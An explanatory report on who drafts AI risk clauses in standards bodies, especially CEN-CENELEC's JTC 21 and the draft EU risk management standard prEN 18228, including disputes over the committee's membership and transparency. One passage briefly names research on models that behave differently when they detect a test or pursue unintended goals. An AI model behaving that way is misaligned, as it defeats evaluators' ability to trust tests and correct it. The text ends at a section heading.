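# Who Judges AI Risk Inside Technical Standards Bodies

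## What do standards bodies decide when they write about AI risk?

A technical standard is a document that describes an agreed way of doing something, so that different people can do it the same way. Standards set the size of a sheet of paper, the strength of a child's car seat and the format of an email. CEN-CENELEC's *European Standards*, from the official European standards organisations, defines a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules or guidelines "for common and repeated use". Following a standard is normally voluntary, but a law can encourage it by attaching a legal benefit, as the European Union's AI Act of 2024 does for artificial intelligence.

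Much of the content of AI standards is ordinary engineering, but their risk clauses set out how a company should identify, estimate, accept or reduce the risks of its AI system. A risk clause for a ladder can specify a load and a test, but nobody has an agreed figure for software that ranks job applicants, so the drafters must choose one, describe a procedure for choosing one, or leave the choice to the company. Any of these decisions settles something about how much harm other people should bear. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, said that drafters of the European standards face "not only technical but also broader discretionary choices" about the design and use of high-risk systems.

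### The four bodies

CEN and CENELEC are the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standards. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries, such as DIN in Germany and BSI in the United Kingdom. CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Someone who wants to work on its texts applies to a national standards body, which appoints experts and runs a mirror committee, a group that follows the European work and settles the national position. Countries vote, rather than individual experts. Outside organisations can comment but not vote. They include the Annex III organisations, four EU-funded bodies that represent small firms, consumers, the environment and workers. National bodies sell the finished text, but drafts are easier to see while they are open for comment. By CEN's own count for 2025, 31 of the 34 national bodies put them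 on an online platform.

SC 42 is the AI subcommittee run jointly by ISO and IEC, the two large international standards organisations. It is also organised by national membership, but covers more of the world, including China and the United States. Each participating country has one vote, and experts take part through their national body. Liaison organisations may contribute text but cannot vote. Most of its standards are for sale.

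ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, began with telephone networks and now also writes about AI security. Companies, universities and public agencies join it directly and pay a fee. These members vote on most documents themselves, with votes weighted by each member's size, while national bodies vote on formal European Standards. Anyone can download the published documents for free.

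The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the protocols that computers use to exchange data over the internet. It has no members. Any individual may join a mailing list or submit an Internet-Draft, a working document with no standing until the IETF adopts and approves it. Group chairs look for "rough consensus" instead of counting votes. All IETF documents are free.

On paper, the four bodies differ a good deal in how open they are. Unexpectedly, the one whose texts carry the most legal weight in Europe is among those that make it harder for an individual to join and to read their texts.

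### How a European standard comes about

The European Commission starts the process for standards that support an EU law by sending a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, which may refuse it. If they accept, the work goes to a technical committee (JTC 21 for AI), and the member countries stop their own projects on the same subject. The result is a harmonised standard.

A working group of experts writes the text. One of them, the project leader or editor, keeps the draft, writes much of the wording and proposes how to resolve each comment. Agreement at this stage depends more on judgment than on counting votes. According to CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, the convenor who chairs the group evaluates, with the group's assent, whether the participants have reached consensus, and the draft then moves on if they have.

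The draft then goes to public enquiry. Anyone with an interest may comment, but comments go through the national bodies, each of which turns what it receives into a national position and casts a vote. Larger countries' votes count for more. CEN requires members to justify a negative vote. CENELEC's rules give Annex III organisations the right to submit an opinion on the draft at this point, but again no vote. A draft that wins full approval can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee reworks it, the convenor finalises the text with the editing committee, if there is one (CENELEC's *Formal Vote* describes this step), and the members vote a second time.

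Under CEN's *Voting policy*, votes on texts that the Commission has requested are counted twice, once for all members and once for only the "Blue-type" members, the national bodies of EU and European Economic Area countries. If the two counts give different results and discussion brings no consensus, the Blue-type members decide. An expert appointed by BSI, the British national body, can therefore draft a risk clause for the AI Act, and BSI can vote on it, but BSI's vote cannot get the clause adopted if the Blue-type members oppose it.

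After a standard is published, every member must adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting national standard. European Commission officials observe the meetings but do not draft. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which gives it legal effect.

Citation brings the presumption of conformity. A company that follows the cited standard counts as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees must prove its case. The company can instead demonstrate compliance another way, but this is usually more expensive and less certain. The standard's Annex Z matches each clause to the legal requirement it is meant to cover and lists what the standard leaves out.

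The wording of a risk clause therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a clause requires a company to set a limit for acceptable harm and document its reasons, but doesn't specify what the limit should be. A company that sets a lax limit and documents it properly can then claim the presumption of conformity. An authority can still try to rebut the presumption, but it starts at a disadvantage.

### What the Commission requested, and when the duties begin

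The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment. The second, covered by Annex I, is AI that serves as a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, or is itself such a product. The European Commission first requested standards for these systems in May 2023. Two years later it replaced that request with the *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which follows the final text of the Act.

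The 2025 request covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43. Articles 9 to 15 deal, in order, with risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products compliant. Article 43 governs conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the rules. The Commission divided the request into ten areas of work. Technical documentation has no area of its own, and CEN and CENELEC are to cover it in the other standards. They must also take ETSI's work into account, above all on cybersecurity.

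The drafters have been late throughout. The original deadline was April 2025. The June 2025 request set a new one of 31 August 2025, ten weeks away. European Parliament Research's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), records that CEN and CENELEC missed both. In *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two organisations announced an exceptional package of measures to speed up the work. A month earlier, JTC 21's secretariat had given EU governments some reasons for the delay, in slides circulated as the Council of the European Union's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025): the subject was technically complex, consensus took time, and many of the experts who had joined were new to drafting standards.

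In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, citing late standards as one reason. A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

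On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286:2026, on quality management, in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). For high-risk systems, Article 40(1) of the Act grants a presumption of conformity with Section 2 of the relevant chapter, but the quality management duty is in Section 3. The 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both sections when it provides for further standards, so the legislators seem to have assumed that the presumption already covers Section 3, but they did not change Article 40(1). The other requested standards, including the one on risk management, were still in development in October 2026.

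### Where judgement enters a risk clause

A firm that sells software for ranking job applicants and wants to follow a risk clause in good faith first needs a list of harms. The software may rank a qualified woman below a less qualified man, or infer a disability from a gap in a CV. Harms can also build up across firms. If every large employer in a region buys the same product, all of them may reject an applicant it scores badly.

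The Act does not settle whether that last harm belongs on the list. Article 9(3) covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design and development, or by supplying adequate technical information. One could argue that no single provider can design away its own market share, but also that a provider can vary its rankings or warn its customers. A standard that offers a checklist of harms will settle the question in practice for most of the firms that use the checklist.

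The next step is to estimate the risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how to combine them. A common method in industry is to score each from one to five and multiply. A trivial harm that happens daily then scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a catastrophe that almost never happens scores 5 × 1 = 5, so the two get equal attention. Someone who finds this absurd can give severity more weight, or require action on every harm in the top severity class, however rare. These are choices about values, although the scoring table makes them look technical. Probabilities can also be hard to estimate. The firm can measure how often its software misranks people in a test set, but for a failure that has never happened, it has to rely on experts' opinions or an argument about how the system works.

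Finally, the provider has to decide when to stop reducing risk, since some will always remain. Article 9(5) requires the provider first to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control those that cannot be eliminated, and then to provide information. The residual risk, which is what remains after these measures, must be such that it "is judged to be acceptable". This wording does not specify who judges, but the provider runs the risk management system and so judges first. An outside assessor or an authority may or may not review the result later.

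A provider makes this decision using its risk acceptability criteria. These could be a numerical ceiling, a comparison with the human recruiters whom the software replaces, or the principle, familiar from British safety law, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a firm keeps reducing a risk until further effort would be out of proportion to the gain. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* argues for reading the Act's "acceptable residual risk" in light of this principle, together with precaution and proportionality. The proposal is reasonable, but someone must still judge what counts as disproportionate. That depends on how much a lost job opportunity weighs against a month of engineering time, and the rejected applicant and the firm will probably weigh them differently. The people drafting prEN 18228, the European standard on AI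 risk management, have to decide how much of this to specify and how much to leave to the company.

### Two meanings of risk

Part of the difficulty is that standards writers have inherited two definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the general international standard on risk management, defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", where the objectives are those of the organisation using the standard. Risk in this sense can be good or bad, and a company may sensibly take on more of it in the hope of profit. The product-safety tradition, which grew up around machinery, toys and medical devices, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, where the harm is to people.

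The two views of risk would give the firm with the ranking software different lists. If it started from its own objectives, it would list lawsuits, fines, bad press and lost customers. The rejected applicant's loss would matter only if she might cause the firm trouble, and she causes none if she never learns why she was rejected. Under the product-safety view, her loss counts in full whether or not it costs the firm money.

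ISO 31000 allows a company to adopt "no unfair rejections" as an objective, and a company that did so would end up with much the same list as under the product-safety approach. But that objective would be optional, and the company could drop it the next year. The product-safety approach developed around injuries, where a crushed hand is plainly worse than a bruise. It offers little help in deciding whether a discriminatory rejection by an AI system is worse than a breach of privacy.

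The Commission's request requires the standards it covers to use the product-safety meaning of risk, and allows them to use international standards only if those are compatible with the Act's definitions and purpose. The Commission set aside ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for AI management systems, as a basis for the quality management duty because, in its view, the standard's goals and definitions do not match the Act's. An expert who joins JTC 21 after a career with ISO 31000 has to unlearn that standard's meaning of risk, and a clause in a European text can end up using the old meaning without anyone intending it.

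### Four kinds of competence

One person seldom has all the knowledge needed to write a good risk clause. AI engineers know how a ranking model fails, which tests reveal the failure and what happens when the data change after release. Risk management specialists know how to search for hazards systematically, how to estimate risk without good data, and why a company should set its criteria for acceptable risk before it sees the results. Lawyers and scholars of fundamental rights can tell whether a difference in scores between men and women is unlawful discrimination, and how serious an interference with a right is when no one has been physically hurt.

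Research on the dangers of advanced AI is another separate field, and a young one. Its researchers study, for instance, whether a capable model behaves differently when it detects a test, whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack, and whether it pursues goals its developers did not intend. An engineer who builds recruitment software may never have needed to read this work. Many of the people who do it are outside safety researchers, which here means that they come from neither the standards profession nor the firms that usually staff the committees.

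The Commission's request requires CEN and CENELEC to gather expertise in fundamental rights and personal data protection, but it has no such requirement for research on advanced AI. The standards must reflect the "state of the art", which the request defines in terms of consolidated findings and accepted good practice. This definition does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage", which would describe much of the research on advanced AI.

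This can fairly be defended, because the request concerns high-risk systems. The dangers that Parliament and Council attributed to such systems in a 2026 regulation were bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, attacks by third parties and lack of transparency, most of which competent engineers already know how to look for. General-purpose models, the large models that can serve many uses and that safety researchers mostly worry about, fall under a different chapter of the Act, for which the Commission had requested no standards by October 2026. But the two categories overlap in actual products. A recruitment tool, for example, can run on a general-purpose model. The 2026 regulation also added a list of technologies for which outside assessors of high-risk systems can seek designation. The list includes systems built on general-purpose models and, under "emerging AI technologies",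 agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks through a series of their own actions. Providers of those systems will use the same risk clauses as other providers.

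## Who sits on the European committee for AI standards?

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of the people on JTC 21, the committee that writes these risk clauses. A campaign group concluded that most of them represented companies or consultancies, but the European Commission later concluded, from the committee's own survey, that most did not.

### The two counts

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, published the first count in *Bias baked in* in January 2025. Its researchers searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21", added people whom other users described as involved, and found a few more through other online profiles, such as those of conference speakers. They identified 143 people.

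| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies together account for 78 people, or 55 per cent. The Observatory's text does not break down the other 29, who presumably include civil servants and staff of national standards bodies.

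The second count comes from JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness, chaired by a representative of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC). The task group sent out a questionnaire in March 2025, and 146 of the 195 eligible members and observers answered, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). In February 2026 the European Commission cited the results in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who was looking into a complaint from the Observatory. The Commission wrote that "civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents" made up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

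Neither the newsletter nor the Commission's reply gives a percentage for any one of those four groups. ETUC points readers to a summary on the committee's website, and the Commission cites results on an online platform that only members and a few officials can open. A trade union has no obvious reason to understate industry's share, which makes the survey more credible. But the Commission gave the Ombudsman the "more than half" figure while defending itself against a complaint.

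### Why they disagree

The Commission had taken the opposite view two months before the survey began. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), dated 8 January, officials acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". They added that civil society clearly had more experts here than in the standards work for other product-safety laws, and that they had no official figures yet. The committee's make-up is unlikely to have changed that much in nine weeks. The 2026 reply does not mention the earlier statement. In 2025, officials may have been going by what they had seen in meetings, where the people who attend and speak may not be representative of everyone on the list.

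Both counts miss people. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, so Corporate Europe Observatory missed at least 57 of them. If JTC 21 had exactly 200 members, the 78 people from companies and consultancies would be 39 per cent, and they would have a majority only if at least 23 of the missing 57 were also from companies or consultancies. That's quite possible, but the Observatory had to assume that the people it missed resembled those it found. Consultants who sell advice on the AI Act, unlike civil servants, have a commercial reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn. This is a reason to suspect bias, although the Observatory wrote that there was "no reason to assume a bias in the self-reporting". The researchers also could not confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was one, although several insiders told them that the list looked accurate.

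Of the 195 people eligible, 146 answered the survey, and ETUC acknowledges that the answers may not be representative. The Commission gave the four groups' share of the answers only as "more than half", which could mean as few as 74 people, or 38 per cent of those eligible. The groups would need at least 98 of the answers, about two thirds, to be sure of a majority among all 195. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, which would inflate civil society's share, though this is a guess.

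How consultants were classified probably explains more of the disagreement than the missing people do. The Observatory grouped them with companies, on the grounds that nobody knows who their clients are. Without consultants, its corporate share falls to 38 per cent. The Ombudsman had asked the European Commission how many members came from private consultancies. The Commission gave no figure for them, but its answer included a category the Ombudsman had not asked about, "independents", which could easily cover self-employed consultants.

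If all 24 consultants in the Observatory's figures counted as independents, they would make up 60 of the 143 members together with the academics and civil society members. Another 12 from the unexplained 29, such as civil servants, would give this group a majority, so the same membership list could be used to support either conclusion. The real shift would probably be smaller, because some of the consultants work for Deloitte or Ernst & Young and would find it harder to call themselves independent.

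Small firms are also hard to classify. Small Business Standards (SBS), the Annex III organisation for small firms, represents companies, but ETUC's December 2025 newsletter lists it under civil society.

Company employees may be the largest group on the committee without being a majority, and who has a majority may depend on how the consultants are classified. Both counts are consistent with this, but neither is good enough to establish it.

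### Why outsiders cannot check

A better count would require knowing who employs each member. The membership list on CEN-CENELEC's platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert, according to the European Commission. A Microsoft employee and a university lecturer from Dublin would both appear under NSAI, the Irish body. In May 2025, the Observatory requested the experts' affiliations under the EU's rules on access to documents, and the responsible Commission department answered that it held no documents showing them. The Observatory did not use its right to ask for a review of that answer. JTC 21's secretariat had not replied to an earlier request for a list of participants.

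Every meeting also opens with a presentation of a code of conduct. The Commission's reply quotes it as covering the use of information "received but not included in official minutes", and only where the person has not consented. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes less of the same sentence, only that participants commit to "revealing neither the identity nor the affiliation of other participants", which makes the rule sound like a complete ban on naming anyone. The fuller wording is close to the usual rule for private seminars, where people may repeat what they heard but not who said it. An expert who mentions that a certain IBM employee sits on the committee, and repeats nothing she said there, does not obviously break it.

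However, participants seem to read the rule more broadly. One, from a non-profit, told the Observatory, "I cannot even discuss who is on the committee." Many others announce their membership on LinkedIn, and the Observatory could not have counted anyone without those announcements.

The official minutes record who attended, but outsiders cannot read them. The European Commission cited data protection and copyright as reasons for withholding both the minutes and the list of members. Copyright seems an odd reason to withhold a list of names. Data protection is a more serious one, but CEN and CENELEC could ask members for their consent, or publish only the number of members from each type of employer.

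The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law. The European Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, and that minutes and experts' contributions never do. On this reasoning, the citation of EN 18286 in October 2026 strengthened the public's claim to read that standard, but not its claim to know who wrote it. The European Ombudsman pointed out in *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) that the Court had taken no position on lists of participants. She closed the case in November with *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), finding no maladministration but encouraging the Commission to press standards bodies for more transparency.

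The Observatory wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The European Commission objected that this would exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. This is a fair objection to excluding people, but not to requiring members to name their employer and, if they are consultants, their clients. On disclosing who belongs to the committee, the Commission wrote only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN-CENELEC's business model. Adach (2026) noted in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for the think tank OpenForum Europe, that the Commission has since proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one that governs European standardisation. The Parliament and the Council could therefore now settle the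 question by law.

### One company in several delegations

The Observatory's more serious allegation is that experts from the same company act together while sitting in different national delegations. A company with offices in several EU countries can join the national standards body in each of them and try to get an expert into each delegation. At JTC 21 meetings, participants hear only a speaker's name and country. Camille Dornier, who used to follow the committee for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told the Observatory that she had seen an expert defend a comment by someone from another country who worked for the same company. An anonymous expert described hearing very similar opinions from people from seven countries, then finding out that "they all have the same line manager".

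If this happens, it could influence the text without a vote. Seven people from seven countries look like broad European agreement to a convenor judging consensus, who might well judge differently if they knew that all seven had the same employer. Some of the Observatory's sources also suggested that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no office. Consultants do not have to declare publicly whom they represent.

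The evidence for this is a small number of interviews, several of them anonymous, and the Observatory does not identify a clause that changed as a result. But the membership rules make the practice possible, and more than one person described seeing it. The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman defends industry's participation in general terms and does not address the point about delegations.

The headcount gives little support to the claim that Big Tech dominates the committee. The Observatory found four current employees each of Microsoft, IBM and Huawei, two representatives of Amazon and at least one current employee of Google. That makes at least 15 people, about a tenth of its sample. More than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies. The claim therefore depends on these Big Tech companies being more active or better coordinated than the rest, which a list of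 members does not show.

### Where the votes come from

A seat on JTC 21 carries no vote of its own, so the membership of the national mirror committees also matters. A few countries publish their membership lists, and Corporate Europe Observatory examined three. In France, industry had more than half of the seats, academics and researchers had 18 per cent, and civil society had 4 per cent. In the United Kingdom, industry had more than half of the seats, and two of the 89 members came from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members came from industry.

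These figures are better evidence than the LinkedIn count because they come from the national bodies' own lists. They cover only three of 34 countries, and the countries that publish their lists may not be typical. But if other mirror committees are similar, industry would have the larger say in how countries vote even if the Commission is right about who sits on JTC 21.

Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, according to the Observatory. A head of delegation must present the country's agreed position, not a personal one, but has some choice in how and when to present it. "You can abstain in a way that gets everyone else to object," one JTC 21 expert said.

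### Members on paper and members who write

Most members of a standards committee do not write standards. An officer on one national AI committee told the Observatory that about twenty people kept track of the work and five at most did the writing. The same is probably true of JTC 21, where following several drafts at once takes more time than most employers will give, though large companies can more easily pay someone to do it. Still, the civil society members who take part told the Observatory that they were very active in the working groups and were improving the texts.

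The gap between the committee's members and the people who write its standards widened in October 2025. To speed up the late standards, the technical board of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up small drafting groups of "already active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments. ETUC's November 2025 newsletter reports that some experts raised concerns, and that the committee's chair drew up a plan to take account of them.

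Both counts predate these drafting groups. A majority among the 195 participants, whether from civil society or from companies, would matter less if other people finished the drafts. The task group asked in its questionnaire how much time people gave to the work, so it should be possible to compare hours by type of employer. That comparison would be more useful than the headcount, but the Commission's reply does not include it.

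### What an employer reveals about competence

The European Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise", and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. Both points are reasonable, because people who build AI systems often know best how those systems fail, and a clause that no company can apply protects nobody. But engineers have no special authority on how much harm is acceptable, and their employers have a direct interest in where that limit is set.

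It also isn't clear that companies have been supplying the technical knowledge. ETUC reported that Commission representatives at the Copenhagen plenary in November 2025 attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. If company employees routinely brought this expertise, a committee with so many of them should not have run short. Perhaps companies send people who know standards procedure instead of engineers, or perhaps the committee has plenty of engineers but too few who know the subjects of the late drafts. The Commission could also take the shortage as a reason to recruit more people from industry.

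Even a complete list of employers would not show whether each member can judge a risk, though it would show what the member's employer stands to gain from a looser clause. Philips had two people in the Observatory's count. Someone who has spent years on the safety of medical scanners may know more about setting limits for acceptable harm than most academics do. DEKRA also had two. It counts as a corporation, but it makes its money by testing and certifying other companies' products, so its interests may differ from those of a company that sells AI.

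The other groups are just as mixed. A university researcher may be an expert in image recognition but never have done a risk assessment. A consumer advocate may recognise unlawful discrimination at once but need help with the statistics in a test report. Representatives of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, attended the Copenhagen meeting as part of their national delegations, so the platform would presumably list them the same way as a delegate from a bank.

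The task group's survey also covered some topics closer to competence. ETUC lists experience in standardisation and familiarity with the AI Act, health, safety and fundamental rights. Respondents assessed themselves, and people can be familiar with fundamental rights without being able to tell how badly a ranking tool infringes them. ETUC's list does not mention experience in estimating risk or in testing AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission cited only the figure on affiliation.

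## Who wrote the EU's draft standard on AI risk management, and what does it leave to the company?

Most providers of high-risk AI will probably rely on prEN 18228, JTC 21's 71-page draft standard on AI risk management, to show that they meet Article 9 of the AI Act. Outsiders cannot trace a clause to the person who proposed it, because the working group's minutes are not public. The European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory in August 2025 that even it did not receive them directly. But public records name several of the people in charge of the text, and a free preview shows the contents list, the scope and most of the definitions. The clauses are only in the paid version, so this section leaves some questions open.

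### A European text instead of an international one

JTC 21 began with a checklist of AI risks. The committee's August 2024 dashboard, which ETUC published with its newsletter, shows that the risk management standard had replaced it. *AI Risk Management*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, dates the project's start to 9 April 2024.

JTC 21 bases its standards on international ones where it can, to save time and avoid conflicting texts. It had already adopted ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on AI risk management, but in 2024 it declined to develop the new standard jointly with ISO and IEC. ETUC attributes this to "the specificities of the European context", without further explanation. The most likely reason is the clash between the two meanings of risk. SC 42's guidance builds on ISO 31000, where risk concerns an organisation's own objectives. According to its scope, prEN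 18228 "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations", and it discusses ISO 31000 in a one-page annex. A joint project would also have given countries outside Europe a vote on a text meant to support EU law.

prEN 18228 takes its definitions of hazard and risk from ISO/IEC Guide 51, the general guide for people who write safety standards, and several other definitions from documents on medical devices. Its main headings follow those of ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, almost one for one, so someone who has managed the risks of insulin pumps would find the draft familiar. Borrowing this structure was sensible, since device makers have worked with ISO 14971 for more than twenty years. But a hiring tool harms people in ways other than the physical injury an insulin pump can cause.

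### The people in charge of the text

The convenor of JTC 21's Working Group 2, which is responsible for the draft, comes from Small Business Standards, according to the European Commission. A convenor judges consensus but does not decide the wording. It is also unclear which wording a small firm would want. It might prefer as few demands as possible, or a fixed limit for acceptable harm, which would save it from hiring a specialist to work one out.

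StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, a page from an EU-funded programme that supports European standards experts, lists two Germans, Christian Grafenauer and Annegrit Seyerlein-Klug, as convenors for this draft. It doesn't list their employers or which group each of them convened. They may have led some of the three smaller groups that the working group set up in 2024, on terminology, risk acceptability and the fit with existing risk management frameworks.

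The first project leader was Renaud di Francesco. The 2024 dashboard names him as editor but gives no employer, though it does for some editors from IBM and Microsoft. He died suddenly at the very end of 2024. ETUC paid tribute to him as a leader who was good at finding compromises and had always supported inclusiveness.

Soon afterwards JTC 21 sent the European Commission working drafts of six standards, including this one. A dozen officials reviewed JTC 21's drafts in February 2025. The Commission says they found problems with the standards' level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. It does not say which criticisms apply to which draft.

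James Gealy of SaferAI later became one of the project leaders. AI Standards Hub's profile, *James Gealy*, calls him "co-project leader" but does not name anyone who shares the role. According to his OECD profile, *James Gealy*, he previously spent fifteen years in the American and European space industries, where he trained satellite operators and worked on the testing and launch of supply craft for the International Space Station. FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), an announcement for an event on 20 May 2026, described him as still co-editing the draft and named Northrop Grumman and Airbus as his former employers.

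A safety non-profit had a staff member in one of the most influential positions on the EU's most important AI risk text. A project leader's say over comments gives him much more influence than someone who merely takes part in the meetings. Gealy's background in spacecraft engineering suits much of the job, because spacecraft engineers have to think about failures that have never happened and that nobody can repair after launch. His profile also mentions practical experience in quality and risk management. Unsurprisingly, this background doesn't make him an authority on discrimination law.

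Other people had to supply that knowledge. CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act* records that ETUC has contributed to the draft. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, sent papers on human oversight, and the consumer organisation ANEC sent papers on the stages of a product's life. According to ETUC's *STAND Newsletter* (2025), JTC 21's inclusiveness group and the AI Standards Hub, a British organisation, held an invitation-only online workshop on 22 April 2025 to inform this standard. None of these records shows which suggestions ended up in the text.

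### The drafting group of October 2025

By autumn 2025 the draft was badly late. iTeh Standards' catalogue page for it, *AI Risk Management*, lists 12 February 2025 as the deadline for sending it to public enquiry.

The risk management draft was probably one of the six delayed drafts that the boards of CEN and CENELEC gave to a small drafting group. CEN-CENELEC did not name the six, but they can be inferred, though not with certainty. Early in 2025, JTC 21 had sent the Commission working drafts on risk management, trustworthiness, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and quality management. By October the quality management draft was about to go to enquiry, and the committee had split the trustworthiness draft in two, which leaves six. But a draft on conformity assessment was also late and could have been included in place of one of these.

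Public accounts don't identify the experts who had concerns about the decision or explain their arguments. CEN-CENELEC responded to the general concern by promising that each text would go back to its working group for final comments and then to an enquiry open to everyone.

The first half of that reply has some substance. In late 2025 the working group was going through more than 400 "reconsideration requests" on the risk management draft, according to ETUC. People file these requests to have the group review how the editor resolved a comment, so whoever wrote the late version evidently did not have final say over the text.

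Comments made during the open enquiry may not change the first edition of the standard. Under the same October decision, JTC 21 can skip the formal vote if the enquiry is positive, and will then deal with the comments in the next version. In that case, CEN's rules allow only editorial changes to the approved text. A consumer group that found a serious flaw during the enquiry could therefore get it fixed in the first edition only if enough countries voted against the draft or the committee decided to hold a formal vote. Enough countries did vote against the first quality management draft in January 2026. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes direct publication after a positive enquiry as the new default for its standards generally.

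Working Group 2 also set aside contributions towards a catalogue of AI risks so that it could finish the draft sooner, and planned to take them up again in 2026. In July 2026 Luxembourg's Portail Qualité listed a checklist of AI risks as still under development, so the project that JTC 21 had dropped in 2024 was back as a separate technical report. Technical reports give information but don't set requirements. For now, a company that wants to know which harms to look for has the five pages of examples in the draft's Annex A.

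### A narrower scope, and an enquiry without a published result

The working group finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission with a revised scope. The older wording, which ETUC was still quoting in February 2026, covered effects on "individuals, organisations, markets and society at large". It also included methods for determining whether a set of measures would achieve an acceptable level of risk. The new scope covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes setting acceptable levels of risk.

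The drafters presumably chose the narrower wording because it follows Article 9 of the Act more closely, but it makes some harms harder to classify. If many employers use the same ranking software and reject the same applicants, the old scope would have covered this as an effect on a market, whereas under the new one a provider would have to treat it as a risk to somebody's rights. A conscientious provider could still include such rejections, because the draft allows for harm to groups and for interference with rights that is "societal or economic".

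The enquiry opened on 7 May 2026, the day the British draft came out, according to BSI's *BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management* (2026). DIN first issued the draft in English only, then replaced it with a bilingual edition in September. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists a German comment period of 11 September to 11 November and a price from €173.40. Neither DIN nor iTeh Standards gives a result for the enquiry. The iTeh page lists a forecast publication date of 30 March 2027, which would leave providers of recruitment software about eight months before their duties begin, if the Commission cites the standard promptly. The October 2025 measures aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

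The enquiry text shows signs of haste. The definition of "intended purpose" cites entry 3.3.1 for "AI system", but that entry defines testing. The definition of informed consent cites the entry for a test report when it should cite the entry for testing in real-world conditions. Editors can correct these errors after the vote, but they raise doubts about how much time the drafters had for the difficult clauses.

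### From hazard to harm

The draft divides the path to an injury into stages, as product-safety standards usually do. The table's right-hand column gives an invented example about a hiring tool, which does not come from the draft.

| Term | Meaning in the draft | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A "potential source of harm" | The training data comes from a firm that seldom hired people with career breaks |
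| Risk scenario | Presumably the events that lead from a hazard to a hazardous situation (the definition is not in the free preview) | The model learns to mark down CVs with gaps |
| Hazardous situation | Circumstances that expose people, property or the environment to a hazard | A woman who spent two years at home with a child applies to an employer that uses the tool |
| Harm | Damage to health, or interference with fundamental rights | The tool rejects her because of the gap, although she is qualified |

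The stages help a provider see where it can intervene. It could change the data, test for the pattern, or have a recruiter look at every CV with a gap. The stages also help it estimate probability. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 applicants have a career break and the tool wrongly rejects one in ten of them. The provider can estimate these two figures separately and multiply them to get 100 people, or 1 per cent of all applicants.

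Risk combines that probability with severity. Under a note to its definition, severity need not be a number, so a provider can use words such as "minor" and "serious". Like the Act, the preview's definitions don't specify how to combine probability and severity. The paid text has two pages on estimation, which may give a company more help.

After estimating a risk, the provider compares the risk with its own limits, a step called risk evaluation. It then controls the risk by working down a hierarchy of measures, verifies that the measures work, and evaluates the remaining risk. A separate clause covers testing, including testing under real conditions.

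The provider must also judge the overall residual risk, because risks that each look tolerable can be unacceptable together. If the same hiring tool also misread foreign degrees and some unusual CV layouts, and each fault denied another 1 per cent of applicants a fair hearing, all three faults would individually be within a 2 per cent limit but could together affect up to 3 per cent of applicants. Once the product is on sale, the provider has to keep collecting information and act on it.

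### What counts as interference with a right

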